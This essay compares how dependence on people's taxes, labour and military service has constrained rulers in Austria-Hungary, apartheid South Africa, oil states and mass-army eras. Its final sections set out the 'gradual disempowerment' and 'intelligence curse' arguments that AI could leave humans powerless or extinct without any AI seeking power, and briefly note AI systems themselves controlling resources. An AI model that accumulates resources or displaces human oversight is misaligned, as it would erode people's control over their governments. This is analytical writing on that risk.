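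In January 1905 a coalition of opposition parties defeated the Liberals, who had governed Hungary throughout the Compromise. The king rejected the coalition's army programme and appointed a general, Géza Fejérváry, to lead a government without a majority. By August local authorities were refusing to hand over taxes or provide conscripts, according to a Vienna cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Austria and Hungary* (1905). Hungary was withholding what the crown needed, as it had in the 1860s.

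This time Franz Joseph could respond by threatening to extend the vote. On 27 July 1905 his interior minister in Budapest, József Kristóffy, told a delegation of socialists that he intended to introduce a bill for universal suffrage. Only about 6 per cent of Hungary's population could vote, and Hungarian was not the first language of roughly half of the kingdom's people, who included Romanians, Slovaks, Croats, Germans and Serbs. If all men could vote, the landowners and gentry who ran the coalition might lose control of the country.

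The threat was well chosen because the king could carry it out without reconquering Hungary. He would also lose little by it, since Austria was moving towards universal male suffrage too and adopted it in 1907. The coalition could avoid the harm by giving way, which Schelling thought essential to any threat. In February 1906 soldiers cleared the parliament building, and in April the coalition took office after dropping its demand on the language of command.

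*The 1903 Crisis of Dualism in Austria-Hungary* (2012) attributes the nationalists' retreat to fear of the new electoral law. Once they had stopped trying to revise the Compromise, Franz Joseph let the law drop. The coalition had promised him electoral reform as part of their deal, but in 1908 its interior minister was preparing a scheme that would give some men more than one vote. The Liberal leader István Tisza attacked even that as too generous.

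Withholding recruits still had some effect, since the army got no lasting increase in its yearly intake for more than two decades, until 1912. Hungary's parliament could stop the king from getting more soldiers, but it could not make him give up command of those he had. It was also vulnerable because it did not represent most of the people whose sons and taxes it was holding back. Franz Joseph could offer those people something their own leaders would not, which gave him an alternative to dealing with parliament, like the other playmate in Emerson's example.

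### The peoples outside the bargain

The people whose votes the coalition had feared gained almost nothing. Romanians and Slovaks supplied recruits and taxes like everyone else in Hungary, but they held only a few seats in parliament, and the government pressed their schools to teach in Hungarian. Croatia did better, with its own assembly and limited self-government under an 1868 settlement with Hungary, but it remained the junior partner.

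In Austria, the Compromise strengthened the position of German speakers. Bohemia was one of the most industrial parts of the monarchy, and its taxes were worth far more to Vienna than those of most provinces, but the Czechs had no parliament with the power to refuse recruits. In 1871 Franz Joseph nearly gave Bohemia a status similar to Hungary's, but German liberals and the Hungarian prime minister, Gyula Andrássy, talked him out of it. Hungary had good reason to object, because the crown could have turned to a third partner instead. The Czechs could still disrupt the Austrian parliament, and the quarrel over their language almost prevented the renewal of 1897, but this never won them a place in the settlement.

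Bosnia-Herzegovina, which the monarchy occupied in 1878, had the weakest position. Austria and Hungary brought it into the customs union and jointly set its taxes on spirits and sugar. The joint finance minister, who administered the province, learned of the terms only after the two governments had agreed on them, and he could object but not veto them.

### Dynasty, army and fear of Russia

A shared monarch, as well as economic dependence, kept Austria and Hungary together. Hungary had made the Compromise with its king before Austria had a government of its own, and Hungarian law based the union on an eighteenth-century agreement to share a ruler and defend each other. If the two parliaments could not agree on the quota, the king decided it. He also appointed both prime ministers and commanded the soldiers who cleared the Hungarian parliament in 1906. The king could therefore end disputes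 when neither half would back down, which trade could not have done.

Many Hungarian politicians also doubted that their country could survive alone between Germany and Russia. In 1867 they insisted that Hungary had no legal duty to repay debts that Vienna had run up without its consent, but they agreed to pay more than 29 million gulden a year towards them, reasoning that Austria's ruin would harm Hungary too. Hungary depended on a large army for protection from Russia, and Austria could not maintain one of that size without Hungarian men. This need for protection would have given Hungary a reason to stay even if the customs union had been worth nothing.

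Economic need fits the repeated renewals, especially the improvised one of 1898, better than it fits the end of the recruits crisis, when Hungary's leaders retreated because they feared losing power at home. Nobody can say from one case how long the customs union would have lasted without a shared king and army. But in 1918 the king and army went first, which gives some idea of how well economic need alone could hold the union together.

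### The break-up

The First World War made Austria's need for Hungarian grain more urgent and gave Hungary less reason to supply it. The blockade cut off overseas imports, harvests fell, and Hungary kept more of its food for its own people and the army. Austrians accused the Hungarians of letting them starve, and the Hungarians pointed out that they were feeding the troops. A cut in the flour ration in January 1918 set off mass strikes in Vienna and other cities. Dependence caused the most anger when one side could no longer supply what the other relied on, as with the peasants and moneylenders of the Russian Empire.

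Defeat destroyed the crown's authority within weeks. The Croatian parliament cut its ties with Austria and Hungary on 29 October 1918, and two days later the Hungarian troops left the common army. The new states inherited pieces of a single economy. Czechoslovakia had much of the industry, Hungary had grain to sell, and Vienna had banks and officials for an empire of about fifty million people. But all of them raised tariffs and tried to produce at home what they had once bought from one another.

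Czechoslovakia's exports to Hungary fell from 37 million dollars in 1924 to less than 7 million in 1937, according to *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1992), the journal of the Austrian State Archives. Overseas sales could not make up for the loss of nearby markets, and 20 to 30 per cent of Czechoslovak industrial workers were unemployed even in good years. The world depression accounts for part of the fall, but governments had begun building up their own protected industries before it started. Liu and Yang's finding that states rearrange their trade when relations worsen helps explain why. Czech industry and Hungarian farming were still complementary, but Hungary wanted back the territory it had lost to Czechoslovakia, and neither government wanted to rely on food or machinery from a neighbour it might have to fight.

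## South Africa: an economy that needed the workers it excluded

Black South Africans did most of the labour in their country's mines and farms and much in its factories, but they could not vote for the government that ruled them. Hungary's leaders, by contrast, could use their parliament to withhold taxes and recruits. From 1948 the National Party, which mainly represented Afrikaners (white South Africans of largely Dutch descent), governed through apartheid, a system of laws that decided by race where people could live and work. The white economy depended on Black workers throughout, but for decades Black workers gained very little from this.

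In *Un camino insurgente a la democracia*, an article comparing South Africa with El Salvador, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood (2001) reports that Black miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911, although productivity had grown enormously. The state held wages down in two main ways. It took land from Black farmers, so more families depended on wages and employers could hire them for less. It also required Black workers in the towns to carry a pass endorsed by their employer. Anyone without a valid pass risked deportation to a rural reserve, so an employer who sacked a worker for union activity could also end his right to live in town.

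Losing their land left workers with less to fall back on, and the pass laws made it dangerous to stop work. The mines also recruited migrants from neighbouring countries. Although the industry needed Black labour, it could easily replace any individual miner who complained.

### Why scarce workers can end up unfree

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a shortage of workers can lead to serfdom as well as to good pay and treatment. If a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land, nobody will work for a landowner who pays less than that, and a landowner who pays 100 sacks keeps nothing.

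Suppose the government gives all the land to a small class of owners. If peasants can still move between estates, the owners will compete for them and have to pay close to 100. But if the government forbids peasants to move, an owner can leave them 50 to live on and take the rest. Domar noted that Russian serfs grew in number while working for themselves half the time or less. He concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can exist together, but not all three.

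Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worthless to them without people to farm it. Peasants were meanwhile leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. The magnates could attract peasants by offering privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers could not compete and wanted the state to end free movement, which it did as the magnates lost power.

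Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain the aftermath of the Black Death, which made labour scarce across England after 1348 but did not bring back serfdom. He suggested that landowners had failed to unite because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract their neighbours' peasants. His model does not explain the government's choice, so it cannot predict whether scarcity will make workers freer or less free. It does explain why scarcity raises the stakes for both workers and employers, since the more a free worker could earn, the more an employer gains by taking away his freedom.

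In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the idea on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. More land per worker led on balance to more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Since all the villagers were serfs, this is evidence about how much lords coerced them, and only indirect evidence about why some countries had serfdom.

South Africa was also rich in land and minerals and short of labour, and white employers used the state to avoid competing for workers. Many business organisations did oppose the limits on Black labour in the towns, much as Russian magnates had opposed limits on peasant movement. But Wood judges that until the 1970s apartheid policy on the whole kept wages low and workers docile.

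### From Durban to the gold mines

In 1960 police at Sharpeville fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws. The government then banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main organisation opposing white rule, and protest declined for more than a decade. It revived in early 1973 in the port city of Durban, where a strike at a brickworks spread until as many as 100,000 workers had walked out. Black unions had no legal standing, and almost any strike by Black workers was illegal. At several factories the strikers refused to choose representatives, so employers and police had no leaders to sack or arrest. Many strikers won small pay rises.

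Three years later police killed schoolchildren in the township of Soweto, and protests spread to more than a hundred urban areas. The government tried to restore calm with limited reforms. From 1979 it allowed Black workers to join legally recognised unions, partly in the hope that registration would make the unions easier to control. Instead, the unions grew rapidly, became more militant, and in 1985 formed a national federation, the Congress of South African Trade Unions.

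A mining executive later told Wood that political discontent had moved into the workplace because it had no other legitimate outlet. He said the state could outlaw an organisation but not the workers. The government could use pass laws and police to punish workers one at a time, but removing everyone who went on strike would have closed the factories it was trying to keep open. The unions gave workers the kind of coalition Emerson had described.

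The biggest test came in August 1987, when the National Union of Mineworkers struck for higher wages in the gold and coal mines. Estimates of the number of strikers range from about 200,000 to 340,000. The strike lasted three weeks. The companies, led by Anglo American, dismissed around 50,000 miners, and the rest went back with small improvements in benefits but without the pay increase they had demanded. Most strikers lived in company hostels and had little money to fall back on, and thousands of unemployed men wanted their jobs.

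The strike failed as a dispute over pay, but an executive told Wood that it had cost the mining companies 150 million dollars and had taught him the value of bargaining in which both sides gain. The owners could outlast the miners, so the miners had less power than their numbers suggested. They still had more than under the old labour laws, because the owners now had to expect another strike.

### How unrest changed what owners wanted

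Strikes were one part of a wider revolt that included boycotts, protests and fighting in the townships. In 1986 the government imposed a severe state of emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists. Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that popular resistance, "although containable militarily, could not be ended", and that its costs mounted until business leaders preferred a settlement.

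Suppose the owners of mines and factories earn 60 under apartheid when workers are quiet, and expect 45 under a democratic government that protects their property. They will support apartheid. If constant unrest costs them 25, they earn only 35 and democracy becomes the better choice, even though the army could still defeat any uprising. But if they expect the new government to seize their companies and leave them with 20, they will keep supporting apartheid. Wood argues that a deal was possible because the opposition accepted economic moderation in return for political rights.

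Her main evidence is a long fall in private investment as unrest grew. The declines followed the Durban strikes, the Soweto uprising and the township revolt of 1984 to 1987. The main interruption was a short recovery around 1980, when the price of gold soared. Long-term private capital began leaving the country after 1977. The rand lost 34 per cent of its value between 1983 and 1985, which made imported machinery more expensive and discouraged investment further.

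Wood draws on several attempts to separate the effect of political unrest on investment from other causes. After accounting for the cost of capital, the rate of profit and how much of their existing capacity firms were using, the economist James Heintz attributed most of the fall in investment between 1971 and 1992 to growing political instability, which he measured by strikes and political detentions. Analysts at South Africa's central bank also listed unrest and fear about the country's future among the main causes. Wood rejects falling profit rates as an explanation because they do not match the timing. Her case therefore rests more on what investors feared would happen than on the profits firms were already losing.

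El Salvador, her other case, can be compared with neighbours that sold coffee on the same world market. During its civil war, Salvadoran coffee production fell by 15.8 per cent between about 1980 and 1991, while production rose by 14.3 per cent in Guatemala and 56.8 per cent in Honduras. Rich Salvadorans moved into shops and services, where employers could rely on competition for jobs rather than soldiers to control workers, and they became more willing to compromise. South Africa's large companies could not escape unrest by moving into other sectors because they already owned businesses across the economy, so unrest hurt nearly all of them.

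In January 1985 all the main business organisations, including conservative Afrikaner ones, pressed the government to introduce common citizenship and end the pass laws. That September a group of leading executives travelled to Zambia to meet the ANC, which was still illegal in South Africa. An official of the Chamber of Mines recalled that in the most troubled areas barricades often kept a fifth of the workforce from getting to work in the morning.

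Wood interviewed South African business leaders after the ANC had come to power, when they had good reason to present themselves as early reformers. Their actions in 1985 are harder to dismiss because they involved political risk. How much the business leaders influenced the government is less certain, because it had begun its own secret talks with the ANC in 1984 and with the ANC's imprisoned leader, Nelson Mandela, in 1985. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk released Mandela and lifted the ban on the ANC, and formal negotiations followed.

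### A share of the cabinet for five years

De Klerk's party knew it would almost certainly lose an election in which everyone could vote. The ANC could promise to share power, but white voters had to consider whether it would keep that promise once it controlled the state. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 therefore guaranteed smaller parties a place in government for up to five years. Any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with 20 could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats.

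Three parties passed the lower threshold in April 1994, with 377 seats between them. The constitution allowed 27 ministers besides the president and deputy presidents. To calculate how many seats a party needed for each post, officials divided 377 by 28, the number of posts plus one, which gave 13.46.

| Party | Seats | Seats divided by 13.46 | Cabinet posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 252 | 18.72 | 18 |
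| National Party | 82 | 6.09 | 6 |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 43 | 3.19 | 3 |

The National Party qualified for a deputy president with two seats to spare, and de Klerk took the job. But the party gained little control over decisions, and no party had a veto. Mandela, as president, had to consult the deputy presidents and try to reach consensus, but if that failed he could decide which ministries each party received. Each party's leader could choose the people who filled its posts.

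White South Africans still held most of the senior posts in the civil service, the army and the police, and a hostile bureaucracy could have crippled the new government by withholding its cooperation. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist allied with the ANC, therefore proposed guaranteeing officials' jobs and pensions, and the settlement kept serving officials in their posts. The constitution also merged the old defence force with the ANC's fighters and other armed groups. It excluded any force whose political organisation boycotted the first election, which gave armed groups a reason to take part.

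White owners could also move their money abroad or stop investing. The ANC had dropped nationalisation from its proposals by 1992, and the interim constitution protected property, allowing the state to take it only in limited circumstances and with compensation. The threat of capital flight had hurt the old government in the 1980s, and according to Wood, business leaders expected it to restrain any future government.

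In May 1996, a day after the constitutional assembly adopted a final constitution with no guaranteed cabinet posts, de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the government. It left at the end of June, almost three years before the interim constitution's guarantee of posts was due to expire. The government carried on without it, because the interim constitution divided cabinet posts among only the parties willing to serve. The party could not use its departure as a threat, since the ANC had a majority in parliament on its own.

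The final constitution kept the protection for property. White South Africans lost their reserved places in government sooner than planned but kept the economic terms, which they could defend by withholding investment. The courts and the ANC's long-standing commitment to a non-racial state also protected white South Africans, so the survival of the property clause is only partial evidence of economic leverage.

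### Sanctions, the Cold War and a shrinking minority

Foreign pressure is the main rival explanation for the end of apartheid. In 1985 international banks refused to renew loans to South Africa, and the government had to suspend repayments. Many countries then imposed trade sanctions. The Chamber of Mines official who described the barricades also said that financial sanctions had hurt.

Wood answers that the sanctions were largely a response to the revolt. The largest wave came after the government declared a partial state of emergency in July 1985, and a statistical study by Kaempfer, Lowenberg and colleagues found that sanctions increased when more Black workers went on strike. This makes it hard to treat sanctions and unrest as competing causes. But it also means workers did not win through their labour alone. They provoked the government into repression that foreign banks and voters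 would not accept, and these foreigners could punish the government without needing anything from the workers.

The end of the Cold War helps explain why de Klerk acted in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell. South African hardliners had long justified repression as a defence against communism, and the ANC could no longer count on Soviet support, so it became less frightening for the government to give way. But the pressure to do so had been building since the 1970s, and business leaders had gone to meet the ANC more than four years before de Klerk acted.

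Population growth was a slower source of pressure. White people made up about a fifth of the population in 1951 and less than a sixth by 1990, which left the state with proportionately fewer white people to staff its army and bureaucracy. The economy also needed more skilled workers than the white minority could supply, so employers had to rely on Black workers for jobs in which they were harder to replace. Population growth therefore worked partly through economic dependence. It helps explain why white leaders might have expected worse terms if they waited, but a trend this gradual cannot explain why the settlement came in the early 1990s.

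Wood chose two countries where long revolts ended in democracy and looked for what they had in common. This method can identify a plausible cause, but it cannot show how often similar revolts fail where the two sides need each other just as much. South Africa's earlier history provides part of that comparison. White employers needed Black workers in 1911 as well as in 1985, but their earlier dependence did not lead to a settlement because workers could not yet withhold their labour on a large scale without being crushed.

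### Exploited people and unwanted people

Even before they could strike effectively, Black South Africans were in a different position from people whose labour nobody wanted. In *Marxist class analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished exploitation from what he called nonexploitative economic oppression. In both, one group is better off because it shuts another out of resources such as land. Exploiters also live off the work of the people they exclude, so they would lose if those people disappeared, whereas nonexploitative oppressors want only the resources and would gain from the disappearance.

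Wright illustrated this with European settlers, who took land from its inhabitants in both southern Africa and North America. In South Africa, the settlers came to rely on those inhabitants as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later miners. Settlers in North America did not depend on Native American labour, so they could pursue genocide when Native Americans resisted losing their land, without losing a workforce. Wright pointed to a nineteenth-century American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one. He observed that nobody says this of workers, because employers want them alive and obedient.

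Needing a group's labour does not reliably prevent mass killing. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers relied on Herero labour and cattle, and the colony's governor opposed destroying the Herero partly because the colony needed workers. German troops still killed most of the Herero between 1904 and 1908. An army at war may care little about what farmers will need next year, and the commander in the field did not depend on Herero labour.

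Wright claimed only that need constrains exploiters and gives the exploited some power. Workers always keep some control over how hard they work, so employers have to pay for supervisors, surveillance and punishment. It can be cheaper to win workers' consent by offering promotion or security, or by persuading them that the system is fair. A group that wants only the land has much less reason to seek consent from the people living on it, and can answer their resistance with force alone.

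## States that do not need their citizens' taxes or soldiers

South African employers needed Black workers alive and working, and governments have had similar reasons to look after their subjects. For most of history, rulers needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, and they sometimes granted political rights in exchange. Some governments can now do without most of those taxes because they have oil revenue, and modern weapons let others do without most of the soldiers. Two works from 2025 draw on this history to argue that AI could cause people to lose their influence over government even if no machine tried to seize power.

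### A ruler who can do without taxpayers

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and hardly taxes its people. Suppose a ruler needs 100 a year and must raise all of it from farmers and merchants. They can hide goods or move money abroad, so without their cooperation he would collect only 50. He may grant them a parliament to secure the other 50. If oil brings in 90, he needs only 10 in taxes and would lose only 5 without their cooperation. He then has much less reason to grant them a parliament, even though they are as productive as before.

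Historians have used this reasoning to explain why representative government grew in early modern England and France, where kings needed money for wars. Specialists on the Middle East applied it in reverse. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants whose money they had once relied on. Laurie Brand found that Jordan's government faced more pressure for representation in the 1980s, when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined. John Waterbury was unconvinced, arguing that heavy taxation in the region had often produced revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

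The Middle East was a poor test of whether oil hinders democracy, because nearly all its governments were authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, therefore compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

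Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score 0.035 points lower five years later (standard error 0.005). For a country as reliant on oil as Angola or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, this means a score roughly 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its profits usually go to private owners instead of the state.

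The effect also depended on how rich a country already was, because oil raises incomes and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Ross considered a country of 20 million people with no oil exports that began to export 10 billion dollars' worth a year. He calculated that it would lose 0.93 points if its income before the discovery was 800 dollars per head, but only 0.16 if it was 8,000 dollars.

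One of the three explanations Ross tested was the "rentier effect", in which governments use oil money to keep taxes low, pay for patronage and prevent independent groups from forming. Countries that relied more on personal and business taxes were more democratic, and adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the link between taxes and democracy faded when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. Government spending accounted for another small part of oil's estimated effect.

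The "repression effect" is the idea that oil pays for soldiers and police. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not employ a larger share of their workforce in them. The "modernisation effect" is the idea that oil makes a country rich without moving its people into the skilled industrial and service jobs that would give them more bargaining power. Higher industrial employment was associated with more democracy, but the evidence that oil had kept people out of such jobs was weak. Ross claimed only tentative support for all three effects.

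### Two centuries of data

Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. This is a problem for his conclusion, because the oil states might have been undemocratic even without oil, for older reasons such as their colonial history.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested whether countries become less democratic as their resource income grows, and concluded that there was no "resource curse". They used records going back as far as 1800 to study 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only 8 became less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical model of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

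Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that no country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so researchers could learn little about oil's effects from most of the two centuries. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then took over their oil industries or forced new contracts on the companies. By one estimate, this raised the governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

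From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least 500 dollars' worth of oil per person count as oil producers. Haber and Menaldo noticed that many oil states became more democratic over time, but they did not compare them with countries that had no oil, most of which moved further and faster toward democracy. The change in oil states therefore does not necessarily mean that oil helped them become more democratic.

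When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found a negative effect in the later period, even with fixed effects. The effect was nearly five times as large when they looked at changes over five years instead of one. They chose the date after seeing the two groups diverge, though the result held for any break between 1982 and 1990. They acknowledged that they could not prove nationalisation caused the change, because the records of it were too poor. Ranjit Lall later found that handling missing data better supported their conclusion over Haber and Menaldo's, but again only for the years after the nationalisations.

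This history supports the rentier argument better than a steady link between oil and dictatorship over two centuries would have. Oil seems to have made little political difference while foreign companies took most of the profit, and to have begun to matter when rulers could spend the money themselves. It has mainly helped existing dictatorships survive, and there is weaker evidence that it destroys democracies.

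### Norway before the oil

Norway was already a democracy when prospectors found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. It adopted a constitution in 1814, its governments had answered to parliament since 1884, and all men and women could vote by 1913. By the mid-1990s fuel exports were worth 13.5 per cent of its GDP, more than in Iran or Indonesia on Ross's figures. His model predicts that this much oil would lower a country's democracy score by about half a point, before counting the benefit of higher income, but Norway remained fully democratic.

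Norway's parliament set up a fund in 1990 to save oil income and invest it abroad. Under current rules, governments should normally spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year, and taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public spending. The government therefore still needs its citizens' taxes, partly because the country's institutions already allowed voters to insist on it.

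Angola had nothing similar to build on. Portugal had ruled it without free elections and left in 1975, when three rival movements were fighting for control. One of them, the MPLA, held the capital and the offshore oil, and it has governed ever since. During the civil war, which lasted until 2002, the government bought weapons with oil money while much of the countryside was outside its control. Fuel exports were worth 45 per cent of GDP in 1996. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund reported a gap of 32 billion dollars in the government's accounts for 2007 to 2010, and later traced most of it to off-budget spending by the state oil company.

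Norway was also much richer and more peaceful than Angola before it had any oil, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to Norway's parliament. But Norway does show that citizens can keep control of a government that no longer depends on them for all its income. Democratic institutions do not have to be older than the oil, since Venezuela already relied on oil revenue when it became a democracy in 1958 and held competitive elections for the next forty years.

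### When armies needed millions of men

Governments have also needed people to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found little sign of a lasting jump in army sizes with the French Revolution, which called on the whole nation to fight and which historians often treat as the start of the mass army. They attribute the growth of armies mainly to railways, which let nineteenth-century states move millions of men to the front and feed them there. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made such large armies less useful, and governments reduced them.

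In 1945 more than 12 million Americans, almost 9 per cent of the population, were in the military. Today about 1.3 million, or 0.4 per cent, are on active duty.

While armies were large, soldiers and their families had a strong claim on the state. Britain dropped the property test for male voters in 1918, when many men who had fought could not otherwise have voted. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage have argued in other work that mass conscription also led governments to tax the rich more heavily, because people risking their lives wanted the wealthy to make a comparable sacrifice.

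The Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of people during the Second World War without giving them a meaningful vote. It could shoot men who refused to fight, so its need for soldiers gave them no more leverage than South African miners had under the pass laws. Americans kept the vote when their government stopped drafting them in 1973. The top rate of income tax has since fallen from 70 to 37 per cent, but for many reasons besides the end of the draft. The American case suggests that political rights can outlast the need for soldiers, at least in a country that still needs its people as workers and taxpayers.

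### Soldiers who refuse orders

Even a small army can restrain a ruler if its soldiers may refuse to attack their own people. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting about food and the war. The next day one regiment mutinied, others followed, and within a week the tsar had abdicated. A ruler who orders soldiers to shoot risks his own position, because once one unit openly refuses, the others know that they can too. He therefore has some reason to avoid situations where he would need to give that order, even if his army has never disobeyed him.

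Rulers can lower the risk of soldiers refusing to suppress protests by making those soldiers easier to replace. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders removed him, brought in units from other parts of the country, and crushed the protests. In Bahrain, where most citizens are Shia Muslims, the Sunni royal family has kept nearly all Shia out of the army and recruited many of its police abroad. When mass protests threatened the family in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to help. These forces had few ties to the crowds, so the protesters had little hope of winning them over.

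Xu's refusal failed because other officers were willing to take his place. Autonomous weapons could make every soldier replaceable in this way, and so remove a limit on what even the harshest dictators have been able to order.

### What AI would add

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from oil states to whole societies. People deliberately steer governments and markets when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because states, economies and cultures cannot run without them and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. If AI takes over the work, the pressure to do so weakens, and votes and strikes also lose much of their force.

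They start with the economy, where pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Businesses make what people want mainly because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their labour. If AI displaces that labour, income will by default go to whoever owns the AI, or to the systems themselves if they control resources, and businesses will make what the new recipients want.

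Once most of a state's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies, it loses less by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. AI can also watch the population, spot unrest early and replace police and soldiers who might have refused orders. As officials leave more of the drafting and interpretation of laws to AI, citizens may find it harder to understand or challenge what the government does.

The argument also applies to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread even when they ruin the people who hold them.

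All of this could happen even if no AI wanted power. A company automates because its rivals do, and a government adopts AI weapons because its enemies might. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and an extreme one, in which people can no longer afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think the extreme outcome could end in human extinction.

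Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the resource curse. It mainly concerns the people who run companies and governments. In their account, firms stop hiring junior staff when AI can do the work more cheaply, and then automate one level after another up to the executives. As profits and tax revenue come to depend on AI instead of workers, powerful people gain less from paying for other people's education and health. The rulers of many oil states have neglected both for similar reasons.

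Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted much of this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the whole population and may fail without it, and that today's autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders. Because his company builds AI, he has no obvious commercial motive for saying this, but his essay offers no new evidence.

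### Remedies

Drago and Laine propose to "avert, diffuse, democratise". They would develop defences against AI-assisted attacks and accidents, so governments have less reason to put all powerful AI under central control. They would then spread AI tools that make individuals more productive and that their users control, and strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic value. The plan depends heavily on people remaining useful when they work with AI. If machines eventually do better without human help, a person who owns a good AI model may have far less to offer than a company with a million copies and the computers to run them.

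Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and what share of GDP it earns. Governments could require human oversight, tax AI income to support people, and restrict what AI systems may own. People could use AI delegates to represent them in negotiations too fast or complicated to follow. But limits on AI cost money, so companies would try to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat the limits mostly as stopgaps and concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan".

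### Would people let it happen?

An obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would notice they were losing control and stop it, especially if they had capable, faithful AI advisers. Voters could ask their advisers whether a law would weaken their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that seeing a danger does not remove the competition that drives it. A company whose owners insist on approving every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics. These are good reasons to expect pressure, but they do not show that governments would fail to resist it. States have often limited profitable activities, including child labour, when enough voters demanded it.

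Governments could also tax AI and share out the proceeds, or give everyone shares in AI companies. But a state that pays most of its citizens' income has leverage over them and needs little from them, so redistribution would make people safer only as long as they controlled the state. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning wealth does not guarantee power when the economy changes quickly. England's landowners were rich and dominant when the industrial revolution began, but lost much of their influence to industrialists.

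Pensioners pay less tax than workers and cannot fight, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them and compete for their votes. Workers' leverage may partly protect pensioners, since workers might object if the state abandoned their parents, and they expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners also benefit from laws, habits and moral beliefs that do not depend on their usefulness. Their position, like Americans keeping the vote after the draft ended, suggests that rights can survive the loss of one source of bargaining power, but it does not show whether rights would survive if everyone lost every source at once.

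*Gradual Disempowerment* also simplifies the history behind the argument. It treats public schools as a response to states' need for capable citizens and cites a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argued that governments often built primary schools after civil wars and uprisings to teach obedience. Those governments were responding to people's power to do harm at least as much as to their usefulness. If fear of revolt did more than economic need to win people schools and votes, automating the police and army could matter more than automating offices and factories.

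### Where the comparison with oil fails

Oil states still need many workers. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and they do most of the work. They have little leverage because other migrants are ready to replace them and because their right to stay generally depends on having an employer, as it did for Black workers in South African towns.

Iran's oil workers were harder to replace. By the 1970s the shah's government was earning enormous sums from oil and spending much of the money on the army. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers joined a revolution against him, and production, which had been nearly six million barrels a day, fell too low for export. Soldiers deserted in growing numbers. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government collapsed. Although the shah had not needed most Iranians' taxes, he had depended on a few tens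 of thousands of oil workers and an army that would obey.

Foreign buyers can also refuse to trade. When the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions on Iran in 2012, Iran's oil exports fell by about half within a year. A government that relied on AI might also depend on foreign customers and suppliers, but it would need fewer workers and soldiers than any oil state has needed, so the danger may be greater than in oil states.

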